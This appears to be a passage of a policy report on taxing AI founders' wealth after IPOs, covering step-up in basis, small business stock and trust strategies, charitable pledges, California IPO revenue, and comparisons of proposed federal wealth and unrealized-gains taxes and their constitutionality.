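Borrowing against shares only postpones the tax, because a founder who later sells shares to repay the loan owes it then. If the founder dies before selling, the gain is never subject to income tax. A rule called the step-up in basis resets the shares' purchase price, for tax purposes, to their market value at death, so the heirs can sell immediately, repay the loan and owe no income tax on the earlier growth. In California, where spouses usually own equally what they earn during the marriage, the death of either spouse can reset the price for all the shares they own together.

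The estate tax, a separate federal tax of 40% on what a person leaves above $15 million, offsets part of the advantage. California has no estate tax. The table uses the example of an unmarried California founder with a $20 billion stake, no debts and no plans to give to charity.

| | Keeps the shares until death | Sells shortly before death |
|---|---|---|
| Income tax | None | $7.42 billion |
| Estate tax | $7.99 billion | $5.03 billion |
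| Left for heirs | $12.01 billion | $7.55 billion |

The step-up is worth about $4.5 billion to these heirs, but a gain that escapes income tax this way can still be subject to the 40% estate tax. It is "untaxed" only if it escapes estate tax too. The estate tax does not apply to money left to charity or to a spouse who is a US citizen, and trusts can reduce it further. Most of Anthropic's founders are in their thirties and forties, so for them the step-up is probably decades away, and Congress could change it before then.

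RSUs and nonqualified options get no step-up. If an employee dies before paying tax on them, the heirs owe income tax on the wages instead.

### Small business stock and trusts

Section 1202 of the tax code, the exclusion for qualified small business stock, can remove federal tax on a gain during the owner's lifetime. The owner must have received the shares directly from a company that was in an eligible line of business and under an asset limit. For shares issued between late 2010 and July 4, 2025, the asset limit is $50 million, and the owner must hold the shares for over five years. Each owner can exclude up to $10 million of gain per company, or ten times the shares' original cost if that is more.

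Congress made the exclusion more generous in 2025. For shares issued after July 4 of that year, the asset limit is $75 million and the standard cap is $15 million. Owners can also exclude half the gain after holding the shares for three years and three quarters after four, while the full exclusion still requires five. New shares in SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic don't qualify, because all three companies had passed the asset limit years earlier.

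Anthropic's founders may benefit from the old version of the exclusion. They started the company in 2021 and probably received their first shares before its $124 million funding round that May, so the five-year wait would end in 2026. Each could then exclude $10 million of gain and save $2.38 million in federal tax. California does not recognize the exclusion and would still tax the $10 million. An early employee with a $10 million stake might owe no federal tax on it, but the exclusion would cover only 0.05% of the gain for a founder with $20 billion.

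Owners can multiply the exclusion by giving shares to relatives or to separate trusts, each with its own cap. Twenty such trusts could shelter $200 million, or 1% of the founder's stake. The ten-times rule can matter more to an early investor, who could exclude $200 million after paying $20 million for qualifying shares.

Trusts are more useful against gift and estate tax. In a grantor retained annuity trust, the founder hands over shares and receives fixed yearly payments that add up to the shares' starting value plus interest at a government-set rate. Any growth above that rate goes to the heirs without gift tax. Shares in Anthropic rose about 41% between the spring funding round and the IPO. If a founder had put $100 million of them in such a trust at the spring price, and the trust had ended when the shares were at the IPO price, most of the $41 million increase would have gone to the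 heirs free of gift tax.

The heirs would still owe income tax on the founder's gain when they sold, because shares received as a gift keep the founder's original cost. The IRS confirmed in Revenue Ruling 2023-2 that shares in an irrevocable trust get no step-up if they are outside the founder's taxable estate. Using a trust to avoid estate tax therefore usually means losing the income tax advantage of holding the shares until death. If the trust's terms allow it, the founder can avoid this loss by swapping cash for the shares while alive and owning them personally at death.

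### The founders' pledges

All seven Anthropic founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity, which Pollard values at $112 billion at the IPO price. *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026) reported a lower value because it used the last private share price. The pledge is voluntary and revocable, terms that Canelakes (2026) used as the title of *'Voluntary, revocable'*. A pledge of this kind has no tax effect until the founder transfers shares, and a founder who backs out continues to defer the tax.

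When a donor gives shares to charity, the double benefit that Ellen Aprill describes can be very large. An early employee with high wages who exercised options years ago for almost nothing would keep about $629,000 after tax if she sold $1 million of the shares. If she gave them to charity instead, nobody would pay tax on the gain, and the deduction would cut the tax on her wages by roughly $480,000. The gift would cost her only about $150,000, and the federal and state governments would bear the rest in lost tax revenue.

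Gifts like this used to be rare before an IPO, because few charities could accept private shares. Richard Lowry, a tax strategist at the wealth manager Cresset, told CNBC that a "cottage industry" now helps ordinary startup employees give private stock to donor-advised funds, accounts from which the donor recommends grants. Anthropic adds to the incentive by matching employees' gifts, in some cases three to one, according to Canelakes. Employees who give newly delivered RSU shares get only the deduction, because they have already paid tax on the shares' value.

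The founders can use much less of the deduction than Aprill's description might suggest. Gifts of appreciated stock to a public charity can offset at most 30% of the donor's income in any one year, and the limit for most private foundations is 20%. Donors can carry the excess forward for five years. A founder who gave away $16 billion and eventually sold the remaining $4 billion could deduct only about $1.2 billion, less than a tenth of the gift, unless they had some other huge source of income.

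The untaxed gain is therefore the main benefit for founders. If they had sold the $112 billion of shares they pledged, they would have owed about $42 billion in tax at the combined federal and California rate of 37.1%. According to UCLA Law, members of Congress have raised this loss of revenue in particular, in a wider debate about the oversight of tax-exempt groups. The actual loss depends on what the founders would otherwise have done with the shares. If they would have held them until death, much of that income tax would never have been due.

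Supporters of the gifts reply, with good reason, that donated wealth is no longer private, because donors can't take the shares back or spend them on a house. The money could also do a great deal of good. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that leading AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to intended giving, and the philosopher Peter Singer told Pollard that this was a "once-in-a-lifetime" opportunity to reduce extreme poverty. Dina (2026), in *Tech IPOs could deliver tens of billions to effective-altruist philanthropy*, expects much of the money to go to effective altruism, a movement that looks for the causes where each dollar does the most good. Some of those causes, such as AI safety research, concern the donors' own industry.

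The reply is weaker about power than about consumption. A founder can sit on the board of a private foundation, which must spend about 5% of its assets each year, or advise a donor-advised fund, which has no such minimum. Charities may not support candidates, and private foundations face heavy taxes if they lobby. But founders can also give appreciated shares to a social welfare group, a nonprofit that may lobby freely and do some election work without naming its donors. They would get no deduction, but they would owe no tax on the gain or the gift. The group could usually sell the shares with little or no tax. That route should matter more than the charitable deduction to someone worried about political influence.

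### What the listings bring in

California's tax receipts are the best evidence that at least some AI stock is taxed. In *IPO helps state income taxes soar in November*, Sisney (2026) reports that the state collected $10.7 billion in personal and corporate income tax in November, $2.2 billion more than budgeted. The Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises state lawmakers, attributed roughly $1 billion to tax that employers withheld in connection with Anthropic's IPO.

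California employers usually withhold 10.23% from stock pay, so $1 billion in withholding implies just under $10 billion of stock pay became taxable. Since the top rate is 13.3%, the employees may owe another $300 million or so when they file. The state should collect more as they exercise options, receive further RSUs and sell shares after the lock-up. Even so, the $1 billion is less than 1% of the $146.7 billion in personal income tax that the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2026-27 Budget* (2026) forecast for the fiscal year.

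State officials had been wary of forecasting revenue from the listings. The governor's May budget described them as an upside risk but made no explicit adjustment for them, Sisney noted in *"Upside" and "downside" for May Revision estimates*. As of June, neither the Legislative Analyst's Office nor the Department of Finance had published an estimate for any of the three companies, CNBC found. The Legislative Analyst's Office expected SpaceX's listing to bring in money more slowly and less predictably than past IPOs had, partly because the company's employees had already paid tax on their RSUs. Staff at all three companies had also been able to sell some shares privately, including in a $6.6 billion sale at OpenAI in October 2025. Sellers owe tax on those gains too, but the state collects it before the listing.

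Facebook's 2012 listing shows why officials were cautious. That February, the Legislative Analyst's Office thought it could bring California as much as $2.45 billion over five years, according to CNNMoney's *California expected to reap Facebook windfall* (2012). By late May, the governor was counting on about $1.5 billion, assuming a price of $35 a share, but the stock had closed at $28.19, the Los Angeles Times' *Facebook’s stock price dives, and California could take hit* (2012) reported. The Department of Finance eventually put the revenue at $1.3 billion. Anthropic listed at a fully diluted value of about $1.5 trillion, roughly 14 times Facebook's $104 billion. Its listing brought in less tax revenue in its first month than Facebook's did in total, but the Facebook figure covers a much longer period.

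The wider AI boom has mattered more to California than any one listing. Stock pay at some of the state's largest technology companies accounted for about 10% of all income tax withholding in 2025, according to Piedmont Exedra's *California tax revenue getting a boost from AI boom*. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2027-28 Budget* (2026), published the day before Anthropic's debut, found that income tax collections had grown at twice their historical rate for three years, driven by stock pay and investment gains. It also warned that a market crash would produce annual deficits of more than $30 billion. California therefore does tax stock wealth and depends heavily on the revenue, but it collects mainly from people who receive or sell shares.

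California can tax stock pay for work done in the state even after the employee leaves, but a founder who moves to Texas before selling generally owes California nothing on the gain. Musk already lives in Texas, which has no income tax. Michael Ewens, a finance professor at Columbia, told CNBC that heavy tax bills might also drive newly rich employees away and deprive the state of the companies they would have started.

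Federal forecasts don't normally show the revenue from individual listings, but the California figure allows a rough estimate. At the top rates, $10 billion of stock pay would produce about $3.9 billion in federal income and Medicare tax, plus whatever employees in other states owe. Anthropic can ordinarily deduct the same pay from its taxable profits, which could eventually reduce the government's gain by up to $2 billion.

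### How much is untaxed

At the offering price, Anthropic's founders and employees had claims worth about $375 billion. The November withholding implies that nearly $10 billion of this became taxable as wages, and existing owners sold another $2 billion. Only about 3% of the total had led to a tax bill by the end of the month. This estimate leaves out shares that employees already owned and any tax they had paid on them. The campaigners are right that nearly all of this wealth is untaxed, if "untaxed" means "not yet taxed."

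Their claim is much weaker if they mean "never taxed." Employees hold about $225 billion of the remainder, and most of it will face income tax at some point. RSUs are taxed as wages when the employee receives the shares, and nonqualified options when the employee exercises them. Neither a loan nor the employee's death prevents that. Incentive options are a partial exception, because the shares they produce can get a step-up. Some awards will also be lost when employees leave or the price falls, but then there is no gain to tax.

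If the founders keep their pledges, about $111 billion of their $139 billion will leave their ownership and permanently escape income tax. If they instead hold everything until they die, the whole $139 billion will escape income tax, and the estate tax will be the only large tax left to pay. If they sold it all as California residents, they would owe roughly $52 billion in tax.

Musk's unrestricted SpaceX shares are worth $643 billion, more than all the Anthropic claims combined, and he owes no income tax on any gain in them until he sells. If he earns his restricted shares, their value will ordinarily count as wages. A billion of them depend on a Mars colony reaching a million inhabitants, and at the offering price they would bring a federal tax bill of more than $50 billion.

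## Taxes proposed for AI fortunes and what each would take

The petition for a tax on IPO windfalls gives no rate, but members of Congress and economists have drafted several taxes that would apply to a founder's shares before they are sold. Some would tax everything a person owns, some only the growth in its value, and one the company's own stock. To compare them, suppose a founder has no debts and owns $20 billion in listed shares, bought for almost nothing, whose price stays the same for ten years. The figures below cover only federal tax and assume the founder pays it with money from other sources.

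### Annual wealth taxes

Senator Elizabeth Warren's bill has the lowest threshold. Under the *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026* (Senator Warren's office, 2026), a household would pay 2% a year on net worth between $50 million and $1 billion and 3% on anything above that. The IRS would audit at least 30% of these households each year. Anyone who renounced US citizenship would owe 40% of their net worth above $50 million.

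The founder's first tax bill would be $589 million. Later bills would shrink slightly as the fortune did, and about $14.8 billion would remain after ten years. A flat 2% tax would leave $16.3 billion.

The Berkeley economists Saez and Zucman (2026) estimated for Warren that about 260,000 families would pay the tax and that it would raise $6.17 trillion over ten years. They assumed that families would avoid or evade 15% of the tax, and that the taxed wealth would still grow by 4% a year, as fast as the economy, because the largest fortunes have historically outgrown average wealth by more than the tax would take. The designers of the tax thus expect it to raise a great deal of money without reducing the wealth of the richest relative to everyone else's.

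The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Ro Khanna, would tax the largest fortunes much more heavily. Congress Docket's *Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act* describes it as a 5% annual tax on net assets above $1 billion, measured on the last day of the year under rules like those of the estate tax. It would cost the founder $950 million in the first year and leave about $12.4 billion after ten years. *The Make Billionaires Pay Their Fair Share Act*, from Sanders's office, counts 938 people who would owe the tax and puts Musk's first bill at $42 billion, based on his $833 billion net worth before the SpaceX listing.

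Both results depend heavily on assuming a flat share price. If the price rose 5% a year, the founder would have about $24 billion after ten years of Warren's tax, instead of $33 billion without it. The Sanders and Khanna rate would keep the fortune at almost exactly $20 billion.

### An annual tax on unrealized gains

U.S. Senator Ron Wyden's *Billionaires Income Tax Act* (2025) would tax growth in billionaires' wealth as income, even if they sell nothing. A billionaire who holds listed shares at the end of the year would owe tax as if they had sold them that day, a method called marking to market. The profit would be treated as a long-term gain, so the top federal rate would be today's 23.8%. In later years, only further growth would be taxed.

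According to *The Billionaires Income Tax* (2025), a summary from the office of Senator Fetterman, who cosponsored the bill, the tax would apply to fewer than 1,000 taxpayers. To qualify, a person must have more than $100 million in yearly income or more than $1 billion in assets for three consecutive years. Someone who had just become a billionaire through an AI listing might therefore owe nothing at first, but the whole gain would become taxable once they qualified.

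In the first year, the founder would owe tax on all the growth since the company began, but could spread the payment over five years. The founder could also set aside up to $1 billion of stock in one company, and the law would treat that stock like an asset with no market price. The tax on the other $19 billion would be $4.52 billion, leaving the founder with about $15.5 billion. If the shares didn't rise further in value, the founder would owe nothing more until selling or transferring the set-aside stock.

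Billionaires would still pay tax on private companies, real estate and other assets without a market price only when they sold or transferred them, but they would owe interest for the years of delay. The rate would be the short-term federal rate plus one percentage point, and tax and interest together couldn't exceed 49% of the gain. The bill would also end the step-up in basis for the people it covers, so death would no longer eliminate the income tax on their gains.

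### A tax at the listing

None of these bills taxes the IPO itself. Saez and Zucman (2021) offer the closest detailed design in *How to Get $1 Trillion from 1000 Billionaires*. They proposed treating every billionaire's gains as realized on April 1, 2021, and taxing them once at 43.4%, the top rate President Biden then planned. A listing tax could work the same way, treating the shares as sold on the date of the IPO.

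At today's 23.8%, the founder would owe $4.76 billion and keep about $15.2 billion. At 43.4%, the founder would keep $11.3 billion.

A listing tax would still need a rule for which share price to use. Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offering price on their first day, so a founder with 240 million of them would owe about $800 million more if the tax used the closing price. The tax would also give companies a reason to stay private, which is a serious weakness given that OpenAI has already put off its IPO.

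### Paying capital gains tax in advance

*Capital Gains Withholding* (Saez, Yagan and Zucman, 2021) proposed a tax more like wage withholding. People worth more than $50 million would prepay part of the tax on their unrealized gains each year. The annual rate would be one-tenth of the top capital gains rate, and payments would stop once they had prepaid 90% of the tax they would owe if they sold.

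With today's 20% rate, the calculation for the founder is:

- Annual prepayment: 20% ÷ 10 × $20 billion = $400 million
- Maximum prepayment: 90% × 20% × $20 billion = $3.6 billion
- Time to reach the maximum: $3.6 billion ÷ $400 million = 9 years

The founder would then have $16.4 billion, plus a $3.6 billion credit against the tax on any future sale. The economists' main version raises the top rate to 39.6%, which nearly doubles the payments and leaves the founder $12.9 billion. It also taxes gains when the owner dies or gives the assets to charity. Under that version, Anthropic's founders would owe about $44 billion if they gave away the $112 billion they have pledged. Those gifts are now free of income tax.

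Raising the rate adds little revenue. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group that estimates the cost of tax plans, projected that the plan would raise $2.23 trillion over ten years with a 39.6% rate and $2.08 trillion with existing rates. Most of the money comes from collecting tax sooner and from ending the exemption at death.

Saez and colleagues also had a political reason for proposing withholding. A later Congress could easily repeal a tax on gains at death before most billionaires had died, but to undo withholding it would have to publicly send billionaires refunds worth billions of dollars each.

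### Half the company for a public fund

Sanders's other bill, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would tax companies instead of people. It would apply to any company that takes in more than $200 million a year from large AI models, AI data centers, the computing equipment for them or advanced robotics. Such a company would have to issue new shares of every class to the Treasury until the Treasury held half of each. It would owe the tax within 90 days.

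The Treasury would receive half of the company as it stands after the new shares are issued. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critique of the bill, explains that a company with 100 shares must therefore create another 100. If it created 50, the Treasury would hold only a third.

The founder would keep every share and pay no cash, but each share would represent half as much of the company. If the company's total value stayed the same, the founder's $20 billion would become $10 billion. Every other shareholder would lose the same proportion, including employees and the index funds that hold workers' retirement savings. That is awkward for campaigners who opposed the listings on behalf of those savers, although the savers would also benefit from the fund's payouts.

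Senator Sanders's bill would make an initial payment of more than $1,000 to everyone in America, according to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The money would come from an annual payout of 5%, or $350 billion a year on $7 trillion. But the bill doesn't require the fund to sell any shares to make the payments, so the cash would have to come largely from dividends. In July, the International Bar Association described OpenAI and Anthropic as operating at significant losses, so large dividends from them seemed unlikely any time soon.

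This bill would do much more than the others to reduce founders' control. A seven-member commission, nominated by the president from congressional lists, would vote the public's shares and put representatives on company boards. Those representatives could favor workers' welfare or public safety over profit without risking a shareholder lawsuit. At Anthropic, the Treasury would apparently receive a second copy of the founders' special voting share. With half of the voting stock, it would be the largest voter but would need at least one other shareholder's support to win a majority.

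Companies with other lines of business would have to separate them from AI within 90 days, and the tax would apply only to the AI part. SpaceX would presumably keep its rockets and hand over half of its AI business. Leddy notes in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that a company with non-AI business could not own equity in the separated AI company. Read literally, this rule could force Amazon and Google to give up their 28% of Anthropic.

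### The same founder under each tax

The table also includes a one-time 5% tax like the one California voters rejected in November. The third column assumes the share price halves just after the authorities set the first bill, which the founder still has to pay. The last column assumes a steady price and shows what remains if the founder eventually sells everything and pays ordinary federal capital gains tax.

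| Tax | Left at a steady price | Left if the price halves | Left after selling everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new tax | $20.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $15.2 billion |
| One-time 5% levy | $19.0 billion | $9.0 billion | $14.2 billion |
| 2% a year for ten years | $16.3 billion | $8.0 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Warren bill, ten years | $14.8 billion | $7.2 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Sanders and Khanna bill, ten years | $12.4 billion | $6.1 billion | $7.6 billion |
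| 23.8% tax at listing | $15.2 billion | $5.2 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Wyden bill | $15.5 billion | $7.7 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Withholding at today's 20% rate | $16.4 billion | $8.2 billion | $15.2 billion |
| Public fund with half the company | $10.0 billion | $5.0 billion | $7.6 billion |

The listing tax, Wyden's bill and withholding would change little except the payment date for founders who would have sold their shares anyway. These measures are aimed mainly at founders who hold their shares until death, who would owe no income tax on their gains under current law. Wealth taxes would take more from both groups because they are charged on top of any tax on a sale.

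The fall in price hurts the founder most under the listing tax. The founder owes $4.76 billion on shares now worth $10 billion, an effective rate of 48%, and could deduct the $10 billion loss only from other capital gains and a little other income. Wyden's bill would let the founder carry the loss back against the gain taxed the year before, which could recover about $2.3 billion. Withholding adjusts to the fall, because later prepayments are based on the lower price and the final bill on the actual sale.

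Under the annual wealth taxes, only the first tax bill would reflect the price before the fall. The public fund would lose half its value, as the founder would, and a payment of $1,000 per person would shrink to $500. Sanders's office states that if AI companies fall in value, "the companies would bear the losses, not the federal government." The Treasury would have paid nothing for its shares, and the bill bars the fund from bailing the companies out, but the public would still bear half the losses as an owner.

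If the founder had no other money and sold shares to pay a wealth tax, those sales would also be taxable. Ten years of a 2% wealth tax would then leave about $15.3 billion instead of $16.3 billion. Wyden's tax avoids this problem because the founder would not be taxed again on the same gain when selling the shares.

### What AI companies and their heads have offered

Some of the people these taxes would hit have also suggested taxes. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on supporting people who lose income to AI. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* that Amodei suggested taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income.

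The headline makes the offer sound firmer than it was. Amodei was describing a future in which AI lowers the demand for labor more or less permanently, and he didn't specify a tax rate. Anthropic's accompanying proposals also mention sovereign wealth funds and sharing equity with the public, but for a scenario of "unprecedented" unemployment, more severe than one in which it reaches 10%. The US unemployment rate was then 4.3%.

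A higher capital gains tax would be simple to administer, but a founder who never sells would not pay it. Raising the main rate from 20% to 39.6% would cost the example founder $3.9 billion on a full sale. The increase would not apply to the shares that Amodei and his colleagues have promised to charity, unless Congress also taxed the gains on gifts.

OpenAI's own proposals, published in April, included moving taxes from labor to capital and creating a public wealth fund that would give Americans a stake in AI companies, according to Argus Report's *OpenAI Is Preparing for Its IPO. It's Also Proposing Robot Taxes*. Altman met Sanders to discuss public ownership, Huamani reports. The Financial Times later reported that Altman was also talking with President Trump about a 5% government stake in OpenAI, as the International Bar Association noted in July.

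At the $852 billion valuation that Argus Report gives for OpenAI, a 5% stake would be worth about $43 billion, or roughly $125 for each American. If OpenAI issued new shares to create the stake, a holder with $20 billion in shares would be left with $19 billion, the same as after a one-time 5% levy. Sanders's bill cites OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals as evidence that industry leaders support an AI wealth fund. Both companies support some form of the idea, but neither has proposed handing over half its shares and votes.

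### Finding the cash and agreeing on a value

Founders often object that their wealth is in shares and they have little cash. Palmer Luckey, cofounder of the defense technology company Anduril, said California's proposal would force founders to sell large pieces of their companies (Fortune, 2026). The objection is strongest for private companies, whose shares may have few buyers. Once a company has listed and the lock-up has ended, its founders can sell shares on the exchange. Saez and Zucman argue that billionaires can easily borrow money or sell part of their stakes.

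How easily a founder could pay depends on the tax. A founder with $20 billion would have to sell about 4% of their shares to cover the first year of Warren's tax and the capital gains tax on the sale. Musk would find it harder to pay under Wyden's bill. If he qualified this year, he would owe about $153 billion on the gain in his unrestricted SpaceX shares at the offering price. Spread over five years, that is about $31 billion a year, roughly a third of what Anthropic raised in its IPO, and selling that much stock could push the share price down.

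For owners who have no cash, Saez and colleagues would add a government loan for the amount of the tax. The money would go straight to the IRS, with the shares as security. If the company fails, the owner gets the prepaid tax back with interest and the refund repays the loan, so the owner can't lose money by having paid tax on a gain that disappeared.

Valuation is much less of a problem for listed shares, but wealth taxes usually depend on the price on a single day, and that price can move sharply. A stake of 240 million Anthropic shares lost $2 billion in value between the company's first and second closing prices, which would lower the bill from a 5% tax by about $100 million. Congress could instead use an average price over several weeks.

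The two wealth tax bills require an estimate of the value of private shares every year. Wyden's bill avoids this by taxing them when they are sold, but that gives owners a reason to keep companies private. Saez and colleagues calculated that an earlier version of such a plan might have cost Mark Zuckerberg 85% of his Facebook stake if he had waited until 2020 to take the company public. He could have paid nothing by keeping it private and waiting for Congress to repeal the tax. The 49% cap in the current bill reduces the penalty for listing. Withholding can rely on rough estimates of the value of private shares because the final tax depends on the sale price.

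Supervoting shares raise a different problem. Garry Tan, who heads the startup investor Y Combinator, warned that California's proposal could value the stake of a founder with 3% of a company's stock and 30% of its votes as if they owned 30% of the company, Fortune reports. Khanna supported the California tax but conceded that its language needed work, and did not want it to cover illiquid stakes or voting shares. A wealth tax with that exception would miss much AI wealth, including most of Musk's, which is in supervoting shares. Saez and Zucman also warn that exempting any kind of asset encourages rich people to move their money into it.

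### Control and investment

Founders who sell shares to pay tax also give up votes, which worries those who want to pursue long projects without answering to the market. Wyden's $1 billion allowance is meant to help, but it would protect only 5% of a $20 billion stake and a tiny part of Musk's. Their companies' voting rules protect Musk and Anthropic's founders far better than the allowance would. Someone who fears entrenchment could reasonably complain that these taxes take too little control from founders.

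Opponents also expect less investment. Reason's *The Hidden Costs of Elizabeth Warren's 'Ultra-Millionaire' Tax* (2026) argues that the tax would slow economic growth and hurt middle-class Americans. This could happen, for example, if rich households paid the tax with money they would otherwise have invested and the government spent it on services, leaving less to finance companies. Saez and Zucman expect Warren's tax to raise $514 billion in its first year, about 1.7% of GDP.

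Supporters can answer that childcare and education also make an economy more productive, and that pension funds and foreign investors, who would mostly not owe the tax, could buy the shares that founders sell. Many people also seem unlikely to decide against starting a company because they might one day pay 3% on wealth above a billion dollars. But they might well move elsewhere, and the evidence on that comes from countries that have tried wealth taxes.

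The investment objection is much stronger against the public fund, because the tax also applies to later share sales. Each time the company issued shares, it would have to give the Treasury an equal number for free. If it raised $10 billion for data centers, the Treasury would own half of what the money added, so the other existing shareholders would in effect give it $5 billion. The same rule covers shares delivered to employees. A company with Anthropic's computing commitments would find this very expensive and would probably borrow more instead.

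Critics also object to government ownership. Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute wrote in a post quoted by Leddy that Washington can't stay neutral when it buys from, taxes and investigates AI companies that it partly owns. American Action Forum expects companies to use the government's board seats to win contracts and keep out competitors. It also doubts that government representatives with identical goals on rival boards would avoid coordinating the companies, even though the bill forbids it.

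LPE Project's *What a Tax on AI Can Teach the Left* defends public ownership as compensation, because companies trained their models on the public's work and data, often without consent. This argument is about who deserves the gains and doesn't answer DeHaven's objection. A fund that held shares without voting rights would largely meet that objection, but it would give up the public control that Sanders wants.

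### Can Congress tax a gain before a sale?

The Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states by population. Dividing a wealth tax this way would be nearly unworkable, because a state with many people and few billionaires would have to tax those few at an enormous rate. The Sixteenth Amendment, ratified in 1913, exempts income taxes from this requirement. The legal dispute is therefore about whether a wealth tax is direct, and whether a gain counts as income before the owner realizes it.

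The Supreme Court left the second point unsettled in *Moore v. United States* (2024). The case concerned a one-time tax on Americans who owned shares in foreign companies that had kept their profits abroad. The Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two, but it "sidestepped" whether Congress can tax unrealized gains as income, according to Bloomberg Government's *Revival of the Wealth Tax May Prompt Constitutional Challenges*. The majority reasoned that the foreign company had realized income, which Congress could attribute to the shareholders.

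That reasoning doesn't help much with a founder whose shares have simply risen in price. Four justices, one short of a majority, also took the view that income must be realized. Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch dissented, while Amy Coney Barrett and Samuel Alito agreed only with the result.

Wyden's bill would test this question directly. Its supporters point out that the tax code already applies mark-to-market rules to some taxpayers, such as securities dealers. Saez and colleagues call withholding "a constitutional income tax", since someone with no unrealized gain would owe nothing. But they wrote in 2021, before *Moore*, and a court could still object that the government was collecting money before there was any income. Their strongest reply is that withholding is a refundable deposit and the final tax comes only with a sale, a gift or death.

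The Warren tax and the Sanders and Khanna tax have the additional problem of applying even to someone whose wealth has not grown. Their defenders argue that the country's founders understood "direct taxes" narrowly, as taxes on land and on each person. Sanders calls the AI fund tax an excise, a tax on an activity, which does not have to be divided among the states by population. Companies would probably challenge that label, and might also argue that the government was taking property without compensation. Amodei's suggestion of a higher tax on realized gains is legally much safer than any of these taxes.

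### Where the bills stand

All of these federal bills faced a Republican Congress. Wyden introduced his in September 2025, and the Senate referred it to the Finance Committee. Bloomberg Government counted 21 Senate and 27 House cosponsors, more than the other bills are known to have attracted. Warren's bill went to the same committee on March 26, 2026, with ten cosponsors, according to the Senate's record of the *Ultra-Millionaire Tax Act of 2026*. Representative Pramila Jayapal introduced a House version.

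The Center Square considered the Sanders and Khanna wealth tax unlikely to pass. Sanders introduced the AI fund bill on June 18, six days after SpaceX's shares began trading. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) considered that bill unlikely to become law under Republican control, but reported support within the industry for some way of sharing AI profits with the public. Any of these bills that Congress has not passed by January 3, 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse and need to be reintroduced. The withholding plan and the one-time tax on billionaires' gains remain academic proposals.

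## What tax records show: payments by billionaires and responses to wealth taxes

Supporters of wealth taxes often argue that billionaires pay less than ordinary people, while opponents argue that billionaires would hide their money or leave. Researchers can test both arguments with tax records, which show what people earned, declared, paid and gave away, and often where they lived. The records can't show whether anyone's money changed a law, so the claim that AI fortunes buy influence needs other evidence.

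### What the richest 400 Americans paid

Official statistics usually rank taxpayers by income, so a founder who never sells shares may report too little income to appear in the top group. When taxpayers are ranked this way, tax rates dip slightly at the very top. Beren (2026), in *The Kiplinger Tax Letter Reveals the Top 0.001% of Earners Pay ...*, reports that filers of the 1,531 highest-income returns for 2023 paid an average of 23.61% in federal income tax, compared with 26.27% for the top 1%.

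To find such people, Balkir, Saez and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Tax Do US Billionaires Pay?*, matched the people on *Forbes* magazine's lists of the 400 richest Americans to their tax returns for 2010 to 2020, using names, birth dates and home states. They found a match for 98%.

The tax total includes income taxes at every level of government, payroll taxes, and estate and gift taxes. It also includes each owner's share of their companies' corporate tax and of an estimated property tax on business premises. It leaves out sales taxes, which are tiny relative to incomes of this size.

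The researchers then compared those taxes with what they call economic income. This includes wages and the owner's share of business profits, even profits the company kept. Someone who owns a tenth of a company that earns $1 billion has $100 million of economic income from that stake, whether or not the company pays a dividend. Half of any gain from selling assets also counts, but a rise in the price of unsold shares does not.

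From 2018 to 2020, the richest 400 Americans paid 24% of their economic income in tax and the richest 100 paid 22%, compared with 30% for the whole population. Balkir and colleagues estimated a rate of 45% for top wage earners by adding the top federal income tax rate of 37%, 3.8% for Medicare and about 5% for state tax, rather than measuring it from tax returns. The true average must be a little lower, because the first part of any salary is taxed at lower rates.

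Between 2010 and 2017, the richest 400 paid a tax rate of about 30%, similar to everyone else's. The 2017 tax law then cut the federal corporate rate from 35% to 21% and let businesses deduct the full cost of many investments immediately. As a result, many private businesses that were profitable in their own accounts reported losses to the IRS, and their owners could often deduct those losses from other income.

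### One household, several tax rates

The average household in the top group had $8 billion and paid about $108 million a year in tax, including roughly $50 million in individual income and payroll tax. The table shows the different tax rates these payments can produce, calculated from the averages that Balkir and colleagues published.

| Taxes counted | Compared with | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes, $50 million | Income on the tax return, $189 million | 26% |
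| All taxes, $108 million | Income on the tax return, $189 million | 57% |
| Individual taxes, $50 million | Economic income, $452 million | 11% |
| All taxes, $108 million | Economic income, $452 million | 24% |
| All taxes, $108 million | Wealth, $8 billion | 1.3% |

The 57% and 11% rates both treat company taxes and profits inconsistently. The 57% rate includes the tax that companies paid but leaves out most of the profits they paid it on, while the 11% rate includes those profits but leaves out the tax.

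A well-known White House estimate (2021) had a similar problem. It put the federal income tax rate of the 400 wealthiest families at 8.2%, counting their unrealized gains as income. The Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes on business, objected that much of the gain came from company shares and that the estimate left out corporate tax. This is a fair criticism if 8.2% is read as billionaires' total tax rate, but not if it is read as a measure of how well the income tax reaches their gains.

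AI founders raise a further difficulty, because their companies may have no profits. Suppose a founder's shares rise from $14 billion to $20 billion in a year, and the founder sells none of them. The company loses money and pays the founder a salary of $1 million, on which the tax is about $450,000. The founder's tax rate is then:

- 45% of reported income
- 45% of economic income, since there are no profits to assign to the founder
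- 0.0075% of salary plus the rise in the shares

By the economic-income measure, this founder appears to pay a high tax rate, as a surgeon would. The 24% figure therefore describes owners of established, profitable businesses and can't be applied to the founders of Anthropic or OpenAI while those companies lose money. Showing that AI fortunes are lightly taxed requires counting unrealized gains.

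### The critics' corrections

David Splinter, an economist at Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, reworked the same estimates and got the opposite ranking: 38% for the top 400 and 25% for the population. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, lists the three changes that raise the top rate by 14 percentage points:

- Leaving out part of the gains from asset sales adds 3 points.
- Dividing family fortunes among the relatives who own them adds 8 points.
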